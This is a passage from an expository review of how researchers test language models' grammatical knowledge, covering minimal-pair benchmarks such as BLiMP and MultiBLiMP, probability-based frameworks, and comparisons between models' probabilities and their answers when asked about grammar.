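Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 suites of this kind, nearly all adapted from earlier studies, including the three above. Researchers know them through SyntaxGym, an online platform for such tests, and have used them to compare new network designs, as in *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022). Each suite has about 20 to 30 items, and most items consist of four sentences. A model passes an item only if its surprisals satisfy every inequality that the rule predicts. For agreement there are two:

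P(knows | The farmer near the clerks) > P(know | The farmer near the clerks)

P(know | The farmers near the clerk) > P(knows | The farmers near the clerk)

A model that always favors plural verbs, or that agrees with the nearest noun, passes no items. A model that agrees with the first noun would still pass, because the subject comes first in all three agreement suites. For negative polarity items, Hu and colleagues compare the probability of "any" or "ever" itself in different contexts, which avoids Marvin and Linzen's problem with "most students". A model with randomly ordered probabilities would satisfy all three inequalities about 16% of the time.

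Hu and colleagues trained four network designs on 1 to 42 million words and word pieces of news text. The design affected the scores more than the amount of text did. Perplexity predicted the scores poorly, as Kuncoro and colleagues had also found for agreement. A version of OpenAI's transformer GPT-2 trained on 42 million tokens scored about as well as the original, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. However, this version used the original's list of word pieces, and its score fell sharply when Hu and colleagues trained it on whole words.

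### BLiMP

The most widely used suite is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories that range from agreement to islands and the use of phrases like "fewer than". Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The words are labeled for grammar and meaning so that the program can, for example, choose a suitable object for each verb. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of words, counting a few entries such as "drop by" as one word.

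Twenty people then judged five pairs from each set, giving 6,700 judgments. Warstadt and colleagues kept a set only if the majority agreed with the intended answer on at least four of its five pairs, which excluded two sets. Overall, the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments agreed with it 88.6% of the time. Models are usually compared with the 88.6% figure, which they can exceed.

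A model's accuracy on BLiMP is the percentage of the 67,000 pairs in which the acceptable sentence has the higher string probability. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a general comparison of language models, includes BLiMP but divides each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens. This can change the result if the two sentences differ in number of tokens. Warstadt and colleagues also compared probabilities at the critical word alone and found similar results on average but differences for particular sets.

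GPT-2 was right on 81.5% of the pairs, Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM on 69.8% and a 5-gram model on 61.2%. GPT-2 did best on reflexives (99.6%) and worst on islands (70.6%, compared with 84.9% for people). It averaged 81.3% on filler-gap dependencies, but this average does not show the uneven learning that the four-sentence design can detect. All the models more or less succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it had a gap it should not have.

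Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the amount of training text mattered most, whereas Hu and colleagues found that network design mattered more. The evidence for design is better controlled, since Hu and colleagues trained each design on the same texts, but their largest training set had only 42 million tokens. GPT-2's advantage on BLiMP could come from its roughly 8 billion words of training text, its design or both.

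### The price of templates

Templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", an example given by Warstadt and colleagues. They argue that this does no harm because both sentences of a pair are equally odd. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, reply that oddness might interact with the grammatical contrast, and cite evidence that implausible meanings can affect people's choices even when they are comparing two sentences. Pairing cannot remove such an interaction, because it only removes effects that are the same for both sentences.

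Their more serious objection is that a thousand sentences from one template have nearly the same structure. In all six of BLiMP's sets for subject-verb agreement, the subject is the first noun. In its sets for reflexive agreement, the only noun before the pronoun is the one it must agree with. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each of the 67 sets, using only word order or the presence of a particular word or ending. On average, the rules chose the right sentence 84% of the time, more often than GPT-2 did. Many of the sets therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses sentence structure from one that does not. The result does not show that GPT-2 used such rules, since the researchers wrote them to fit sets they had seen, while GPT-2 had no training on the test.

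Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a collection based on examples from a linguistics journal and a textbook. It has eight plausible, handwritten sentences for each of 519 sentence types, and many people have rated every sentence. A model based on three-word sequences, with a correction for word frequency, did about as well on it as BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on child-sized amounts of text, so a good score on this collection can also come from simple statistics. The eight sentences of each type also allow a test of consistency, because sentences with the same structure should receive similar scores. Within a type, human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.45 or more.

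Templates let researchers generate enough examples of rare constructions, balance singular and plural nouns, and change one thing at a time. Marvin and Linzen needed this control to discover that their LSTM matched verbs to the nearest noun. Researchers who later altered models' internal activity also needed sentences that matched word for word.

### Agreement in 101 languages

Writing templates requires a linguist who knows the language well. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by returning to natural sentences. A program searches treebanks for a subject and its verb, then replaces the verb with a form that differs in number, person or gender. This produced more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement.

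The replacement does not always make a sentence ungrammatical. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and in the treebanks it takes one 84% of the time when the subject comes first. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs match in each language and discarded types of agreement whose match rate was clearly below 90%. With so many languages, they could only spot-check the pairs, so some errors probably remain.

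The two best multilingual models, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. The table groups their scores by how much text each language has on the web, from the most common tenth of the languages to the least common 60%.

| Model | English | Most text | Medium | Least text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 99.0 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 81.1 |
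| Gemma 3, 27B | 98.6 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 78.3 |

Larger models did better, but size was not the only factor. Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a set of small models that each learned a single language from at most a gigabyte of text. Across the 70 languages with a Goldfish model, these models averaged 93.8%, slightly more than Llama 3 (92.6%) and Gemma 3 (93.2%). In 14 languages, the Goldfish model was significantly better than every multilingual model. So a modest amount of text can be enough to learn agreement, and a large model may do worse in a language that makes up only a tiny part of its training data. Models also made more errors when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the wrong one, and when there were attractors. Further training to turn a language model into a chat assistant also lowered scores.

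### Learning from as much text as a child hears

The models that score highly in English have processed far more language than any person. This matters for the poverty of the stimulus, an old argument in linguistics. According to this argument, children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they learn the right rule for certain constructions despite hearing too few examples to work it out. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoSH-Bench, a benchmark that covers four such constructions with nine sets of 500 pairs.

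Two of the four are islands and reflexives. The third is the yes/no question, as in "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front rather than the first auxiliary in the sentence. The fourth is the contraction of "want to" to "wanna", which is possible in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" is the one laughing.

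Yang and colleagues trained small models on 10 to 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech. They estimate that children hear 10 to 50 million words by about age five. They also made versions of the text without any sentence that directly demonstrates one of the rules. The first two columns of scores come from models trained on one of these versions, and the other columns come from models trained on text that still contained those sentences.

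| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words | 5-gram model, same text | Transformer, 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 58.3 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 60.7 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 45.3 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

After training on 10 million words with the direct examples removed, the transformer scored above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that only innate knowledge of syntax can explain such learning. The evidence is stronger for islands than for the other three constructions. The 5-gram model did as well as the transformer on "wanna" and better on questions, so a model can reach those scores using only short word sequences. On reflexives, the transformer scored barely above 50%. Restoring the direct examples to the training text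 made no consistent difference. GPT-2's low score on "wanna" probably reflects its training on written text, where the word is rare.

Scores on questions remained near chance even after training on 100 million words, though children form questions correctly between the ages of about three and five. Yang and colleagues also tried to help the small models, for example by training them first on an artificial language of nested brackets or by steering their attention toward grammatically related words. These changes raised scores on general tests of syntax but did not consistently help with the four constructions. The difficulty is specific to learning from little text, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine sets, including those for questions and islands, and above 95% on seven of them.

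## What a probability comparison shows about grammar

Test suites such as BLiMP are based on the inference that a model has learned something about grammar if it gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. This inference is uncertain because probability also depends on word frequency, meaning and length. Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing probabilities can isolate grammar if both sentences express the same message, but that probability will often fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that are not paired. Even well-matched pairs can mislead if they cover too few words, since a model may inflect a few common verbs correctly and fail on others.

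### The search for a threshold

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical, although neither had presumably ever occurred in conversation. Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would reject both as equally remote from English. Similarly, "whale" and "of" may both have a frequency of zero after "I saw a fragile", but only "whale" gives a grammatical sentence. He also predicted that if someone ranked all word sequences of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical sequences would be scattered throughout the list.

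The argument about unseen sentences works against models that can only count what has already occurred, but not against neural networks, since Gulordava and colleagues' LSTMs usually chose the right form in nonsense sentences they had never encountered. Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, trace the use of language models as experimental subjects to evidence Pereira published in 2000 against Chomsky's view. Chomsky allowed in a footnote that a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax was conceivable, though he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws. His prediction about the ranked list has held up better than the argument about unseen sentences.

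In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) used a similar idea to challenge a paper from the same year, in which Jennifer Hu and others reported that two versions of GPT-3 scored nearly perfectly on sentence pairs. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall below some threshold and ungrammatical ones above it. They calculated each sentence's total surprisal and looked for the threshold that classified the most sentences correctly. The best threshold was right for 60% of the sentences with one model and 58% with the other, hardly better than guessing. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) repeated the analysis in a longer article, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, with 13 other models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. On BLiMP and on a smaller set of sentences, the best thresholds were right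 55% to 61% of the time.

Leivada and colleagues object that researchers test models on pairs of sentences, although people can judge a sentence on its own. They call this a double standard, and they anticipate the defense that a pair controls for word frequency and meaning. They take that defense as a concession, because a model that needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad ones differs from people.

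*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap in probability. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common error but describes an ordinary situation. The other example, about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole, is grammatical, but it is long and describes something unusual. People are almost certainly more likely to produce the first sentence.

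Hu and colleagues also point out a mathematical reason why no threshold on string probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings across a whole language. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a trillion. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so at most a trillion strings can be at least that probable. But grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them, and all but a finite number must be less probable than the ungrammatical string.

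### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues start from the way text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over every message m that could have led to it and over both ways of expressing that message:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability that someone wants to convey the message m. The variable g is 1 if the writer follows the rules of the language and 0 if the writer makes an error, and P(g | m) is the probability of each outcome given the message. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s. The formula describes the people who produced the text, so it can apply to a language model that has no messages of its own, as long as the model matches the frequencies of strings in text reasonably well.

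To make the sum manageable, they assume that each message has exactly one correct string, and each grammatical string exactly one message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, although they describe the same event. They also need a model of errors. Faulty strings tend to resemble the correct one, so the model treats each as the result of one or more small errors. If ε is the probability of making an error at each step and K is the number of errors possible there, a particular error has a probability of about ε/K. For a correct string s and a string s′ that is one error away from it, this gives approximately:

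P(s) ≈ P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m)

The second line assumes that no other likely message is equally close to s′. Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε, which depends only on the error. The correct string should therefore be more probable than the faulty one by about the same factor whether the message is common or strange.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People have the most reason to write about Earth's moon, less reason to write about an unspecified moon, and the least reason to write about several moons. The table lists each of the five ungrammatical strings with the grammatical sentences that differ from it by one word.

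| Ungrammatical string | Correct sentences one change away |
|---|---|
| The moon emerge | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| The moons emerges | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| A moon emerge | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerge | The moons emerge |
| A moons emerges | A moon emerges |

Suppose that in a billion sentences, writers try to write "The moon emerges" 1,000 times and "The moons emerge" once, and that each particular error occurs 1% of the time. "The moon emerges" would then appear about 1,000 times, "The moon emerge" about 10 times and "The moons emerge" about once. The ungrammatical sentence would be rarer than the correct version of the same message, but more common than the correct sentence about several moons. GPT-2 also gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". An accurate model of text should do this, so it isn't evidence that GPT-2 lacks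 the agreement rule.

The example also shows that two strings can differ by a single word and still not make a fair test. Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among the seven minimal pairs in the table. Their formal definition should exclude this pair, because it requires that the ungrammatical string very probably be an attempt at the same message as the grammatical one, and "The moon emerge" is more likely to be a failed attempt at a sentence about one moon.

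They discuss a similar conflict between "Cordelia went to the store herself" and the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". Messages about some man or boy are far more common than messages about someone named Cordelia, so a model could prefer the second sentence and still distinguish correct from incorrect reflexives. The same imbalance can also lead a model to choose correctly without making that distinction. If both sentences ended in "himself", a model would only need to find "he" more probable than "Cordelia".

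### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 existing pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English and two smaller models trained on Chinese text.

Under the framework, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the probability of the message. If string probability depended only on grammaticality, all ungrammatical sentences would instead have the same tiny probability. The probabilities within pairs were strongly correlated in both languages, including in a set of deliberately implausible English pairs. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, which the team measured using a separate model's numerical representations of the sentences. The correlation supports the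 framework only weakly, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities under almost any model.

The comparison with human judgments is a harder test. People's ratings of a sentence depend both on how plausible its message is and on whether it contains an error. Subtracting one rating from the other within a pair should cancel the effect of the message, as it does for log probabilities, so the differences in ratings should correlate with the differences in log probability. Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs based on examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. They dropped the quarter of the pairs whose sentences differed most in wording, including one that contrasted a sentence about apples that fell to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

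The differences correlated in both languages. In English the correlation generally weakened as the meanings diverged, again as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this. The possible reasons Hu and colleagues suggest include that the Chinese pairs varied less in how far their meanings diverged and that the model used to measure meaning in Chinese may have been worse. With so few pairs, the Chinese result is hard to interpret. The test partly answers the charge of a double standard, because people had rated each sentence separately and the team later subtracted the scores within each pair in the same way for people and models.

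The framework's last prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not paired, as Chomsky also held. To measure the separation, Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences of each kind and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

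Hu and colleagues tried raw string probability and four adjusted scores, including the average log probability per token and SLOR, which subtracts the log probability each token would have based on its frequency alone and then averages over the length of the sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that earlier researchers also had to correct for length and word frequency before a recurrent network's log probabilities correlated reasonably with human acceptability ratings, and even then the best correlation was 0.53. In Hu and colleagues' test, the per-token average and SLOR did best, but no score had an AUC above 0.75, even though the same models chose the right sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs.

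An invented example shows how pairs and pooled sentences can give such different results. Suppose every grammatical sentence is exactly 100 times as probable as its ungrammatical partner, so that a model is right on every pair. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithms of the messages' probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. Two messages picked at random will then often differ in probability by a factor of more than 1,000, which is much larger than the factor of 100 due to grammar, so the AUC for the pooled sentences would be only about 0.68.

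The two camps therefore largely agree about the data. Poor separation can't show that a model lacks grammatical knowledge, because even a model that gets every pair right would separate sentences poorly. Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can judge single sentences and that string probability can't replace such judgments. To find out whether models can make them in some other way, researchers have asked models directly and examined their hidden states. A simple classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on hidden states separated unpaired sentences better than probability did. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, decoded grammaticality in 25 models.

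### What a drop in probability can't identify

A newer experiment challenges the use of pairs itself. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, started with 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending of each in four ways. "Cold beer" is less frequent but normal, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is an odd thing to crave, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. If surprisal specifically indicated ungrammaticality, "water cold" should have raised it most.

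In all eight models they tested, the ungrammatical endings raised surprisal more than endings like "cold beer". But endings like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more in the eighth, and endings like "cold laptops" raised it more than the ungrammatical ones in all eight. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual method to judging the saltiness of food by people's faces. Too much salt may always produce a look of disgust, but too much oregano may too, and an experiment that varies only the salt can't show this.

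This is a sound argument against inferring ungrammaticality from a drop in probability alone. It is compatible with Hu and colleagues' framework, in which "cold laptops" is improbable because few people want to convey that message. Researchers who compare "cold water" with "water cold" already know that the two phrases differ in grammar, and they use the probabilities only to test whether the model responds to that difference. That inference depends on how well they constructed the pair.

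It also provides little evidence about what the model is responding to. Leivada and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models may assign higher probability to well-formed sentences simply because such sentences are more common in their training text. The framework doesn't rule this out, because it would apply to any model that reproduced the frequencies of strings in text, whether the model used a rule of grammar or a large collection of word patterns.

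### Where the reply could fail

Hu and colleagues' derivation requires that errors be rare and that their frequency vary little from message to message. They mention one exception, which is that errors are more likely when a message requires one clause inside another inside a third. Agreement with attractors is another exception. Bock and Miller's students made most of their errors after beginnings like "The key to the cabinets". If writers do the same, a model that matches their text should prefer "is" to "are" less strongly after this beginning than after "The key". A weak preference may then reflect what people write rather than a gap in what the model has learned. If some error were more common in text than the correct form, an accurate model would prefer the error.

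The derivation also requires that neither sentence be too close to a much more probable one. Pairing "The moon emerge" with "The moons emerge" violates this condition, because "The moon emerge" is one slip away from the much more probable "The moon emerges". A rare grammatical sentence has the same problem if it is one slip away from a very common one, since much of its probability then comes from failed attempts at the common sentence.

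The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice is that the two sentences share a message. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sentences with different words always differ at least slightly in meaning, and their distance measure is only an approximation. Marvin and Linzen's contrast between "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here" fails this condition because the second sentence can hardly be read as a failed attempt to say the first. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues warn that using loosely matched pairs, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues did, may lead researchers to underestimate what models have learned.

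Finally, the model's probabilities have to be reasonably accurate. This condition is hardest to check for rare sentences, which are often the ones that distinguish a rule of grammar from a habit. If a model fails on a pair of such sentences, it may not have learned the rule, or it may have learned it but estimate the probabilities of rare words badly.

### Any verb, or only the likely ones

Most agreement tests use only a few verbs. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that such tests don't show whether a model would choose the right form of any verb a researcher might put in the sentence, an ability they call systematicity. The tests also don't show whether the verbs the model is likely to produce would have the right form. A model that had learned the correct forms of common verbs in familiar settings, but no general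 rule, could get the verbs it is likely to produce right and still do badly on others.

They proposed a score for each. The equally weighted score is the percentage of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the incorrect one, with every verb counting the same. The model-weighted score adds up the probabilities of all the correct forms and divides the sum by the total probability of correct and incorrect forms:

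model-weighted score = P(correct forms) / (P(correct forms) + P(incorrect forms))

In an example based on theirs, only "be" and "exist" can follow "The keys to the cabinet". The individual probabilities in the table are invented.

| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form | Is the correct form more probable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.60 | is: 0.10 | yes |
| exist | exist: 0.10 | exists: 0.20 | no |

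A standard test that used only "be" would give this model a perfect score. The model's equally weighted score is 1 out of 2, or 50%. Its model-weighted score is (0.60 + 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20), or 70%, which is how often it would produce a correct verb if it sampled the next word from its own probabilities.

Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 verbs and kept those whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens for the model being tested, which left between 980 and 1,265, depending on the model. They inserted these verbs into the agreement templates from Marvin and Linzen and from BLiMP. The table gives the results in percent for the largest version of GPT-2. The model-weighted score measures probability, so it is not directly comparable with the other two scores, which count right and wrong choices.

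| Construction | Standard test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Across a relative clause with its own subject, with "that" | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Inside a reported clause ("the bankers said the author laughs") | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 91 | 75 | 82 |

The equally weighted score was lower than the standard one in every row, and almost always lower for the other three models tested. The standard tests had therefore overestimated how systematically the models applied the agreement rule. Part of GPT-2's drop may come from verb forms that are also nouns, rather than from agreement errors. GPT-2 predicts the verb only from the words before it, and "The officer experience" could continue as "The officer experience is overwhelming". This ambiguity can't explain the whole drop,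 because Google's BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides, scored only 60% to 67% on reported clauses, depending on the version.

The models did worst on verbs they gave low probability, with scores up to 40% lower. When Newman and colleagues tested one version of BERT on sentences with relative clauses, its accuracy was over 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability, but under 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%. The improbability of the message doesn't explain these errors. "The keys to the cabinet exist" and "The keys to the cabinet exists" convey the same message, so its probability should cancel out when the two are compared, however odd the verb. Either the models' estimates are poor for improbable words or their knowledge of agreement doesn't extend to every verb, and we can't determine which from these scores.

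Testing only a few verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. One test filled the gap in "The senators that the skater … are young" with forms of "like", "hate" and "love". BERT scored two out of three because it gave "like" a higher probability than the correct "likes". But the verbs it rated most probable in that position were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and for all four it gave the correct form the higher probability.

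## Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical

Linguists often study what speakers know by asking them whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers can ask a language model the same question. In 2023, OpenAI's models did little better than guessing when asked, yet they assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version of most of the same sentences. Some larger and newer models answer such questions well, but a model's answers and its probabilities can still disagree about particular sentences. Researchers therefore have to say what each measure is evidence of before they use it to argue that a model has or lacks grammatical knowledge.

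### Eighty sentences, ten times each

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 test sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement with attractors, adjective order, and center embedding, which puts one clause inside another inside a third. Half were ungrammatical. One of these began "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and went on to say that the trophy was stolen, without giving "the athlete" a verb such as "won." Each model received every sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers in total.

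The models were right 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". The table gives percentages for each model. Half of the sentences were grammatical, so the last two columns can be calculated from the first two. For example, accuracy on the grammatical sentences equals overall accuracy plus the share of "yes" answers, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model | Correct overall | "Yes" answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
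|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| davinci3 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82.0 | 32.0 |

Davinci3 said "yes" to nearly all the grammatical sentences, but also to 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones. None of the models did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences. They did show some sensitivity to grammar, since each said "yes" more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 points.

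The models also changed their answers from one repetition to the next, giving their less frequent answer to a sentence in an average of 1.84 of the ten repetitions. At the default settings, which Dentella and colleagues used, these models choose their words partly at random, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will answer "no" about twice in ten tries. This randomness does not explain the errors, because the share of "yes" rose to 85% when the team counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence.

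Eighty native speakers of English judged the same sentences. Each speaker judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon, seeing each sentence ten times. The speakers did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. Their answers also became more accurate and more consistent with repetition, while the models' answers did not. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

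### The same sentences in pairs

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) argued that a prompt tests more than grammar. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote that phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer the prompt well, a model has to favor "are", interpret the question, and report the result. A model that did all three perfectly would give each verb the same probability in both tests.

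Hu and Levy (2023) tested six models, including davinci2 and davinci3, on 735 sentence pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP. Some prompts asked about one sentence at a time, and others showed both sentences and asked which was better. The models that did better than chance were more accurate when they saw both sentences. Prompts with both sentences are also the fairer match for probability comparisons, which use two sentences, but comparing probabilities still gave better results in English. In a small test in Chinese, however, davinci3 was right on about 80% of the pairs when asked, while comparing its probabilities gave the right answer on only 60%.

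Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) then reused Dentella and colleagues' 80 sentences in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. For each sentence, they wrote a second that differed only in the feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except center embedding, on which people's judgments had been right only 47.1% of the time.

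More people also tended to accept a sentence when its surprisal was lower relative to its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. Part of this correlation must arise because both people and models favored the grammatical sentences, so it is weaker evidence that the models matched finer differences in acceptability.

Hu and colleagues also found that people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had answered freely and Dentella's team had coded their replies. When the models were given the exact instructions people had received, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. The wording had therefore contributed to the bias, but it did not explain the low accuracy, since both davinci models still scored near chance. Two later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than the people.

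These scores all depend on which sentences count as ungrammatical. Dentella and colleagues classified "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but people accepted sentences like it in 43% of their judgments. Hu and colleagues attribute this to real differences among speakers rather than inattention.

### Judging a sentence alone

Leivada and colleagues made their charge of a double standard in reply to this test, which presented the 80 sentences in pairs. An adult English speaker recognizes the error in "I eated an apple" without seeing "I ate an apple" beside it. In a minimal pair, the experimenter has already found and corrected the error, and the model only has to favor one of the two sentences. Success therefore does not show that the model could have detected the error on its own. Dentella and colleagues add that if critics may dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable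 for models, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

The point about pairs is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a model's probabilities respond to a grammatical contrast. In their later paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same structure as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. The example shows how a model could fail for this reason, but the davinci models' training text presumably contained the word many times, so it doesn't show that they failed for the same reason.

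*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) gives some evidence that answering questions about grammar is a separate ability from knowing grammar. In preliminary tests, models trained only to predict text had trouble producing ungrammatical or truly meaningless sentences on request. The ability to separate grammar from meaning seemed to appear after further training on a small set of instructions and responses, none of which involved judging grammar. If this holds up, the extra training taught the models to use what they had already learned about language. GPT-4's results also weaken the critics' case, because it did better than people when judging the 80 sentences one at a time, as the critics had demanded.

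### Whether answers report probabilities

A model's correct answer does not necessarily report the preference that its probabilities show. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether it does in 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 based on examples in *Linguistic Inquiry*, and worded the question in eight ways. Every model did better than chance, both when asked and when judged by its probabilities. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by their probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked.

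The two measures often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 between them, where 0 means that two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means that they always agree. If, for example, each measure were right on 90% of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this by a quarter of the remaining 18 points, to 86.5%. Both measures would be highly accurate, but each would be right on most of the pairs that the other got wrong.

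To test whether models have special access to their own probabilities, Song and colleagues compared each model with very similar ones, some of which differed only in random seed. If a model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match a similar model's probabilities. On the 294 pairs where the models differed most, the models' answers did not match their own probabilities any better than those of similar models. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result.

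Song and colleagues conclude that models' answers express real knowledge of language, but that this knowledge is distinct from what the models use to assign probabilities. They allow that larger, closed models might behave differently. Sentence probabilities also vary with word choice and meaning, which alone would weaken the match between answers and probabilities, so the low correlations don't establish two separate bodies of knowledge.

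### The comparison in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to the 101 languages of MultiBLiMP, which tests only agreement. For each pair of sentences, they compared the probabilities and asked the model which sentence was grammatical. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model they tested from each of six families, in the version trained to be a chat assistant.

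| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| TinyAya, 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3, 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Average | 78.3 | 69.6 |

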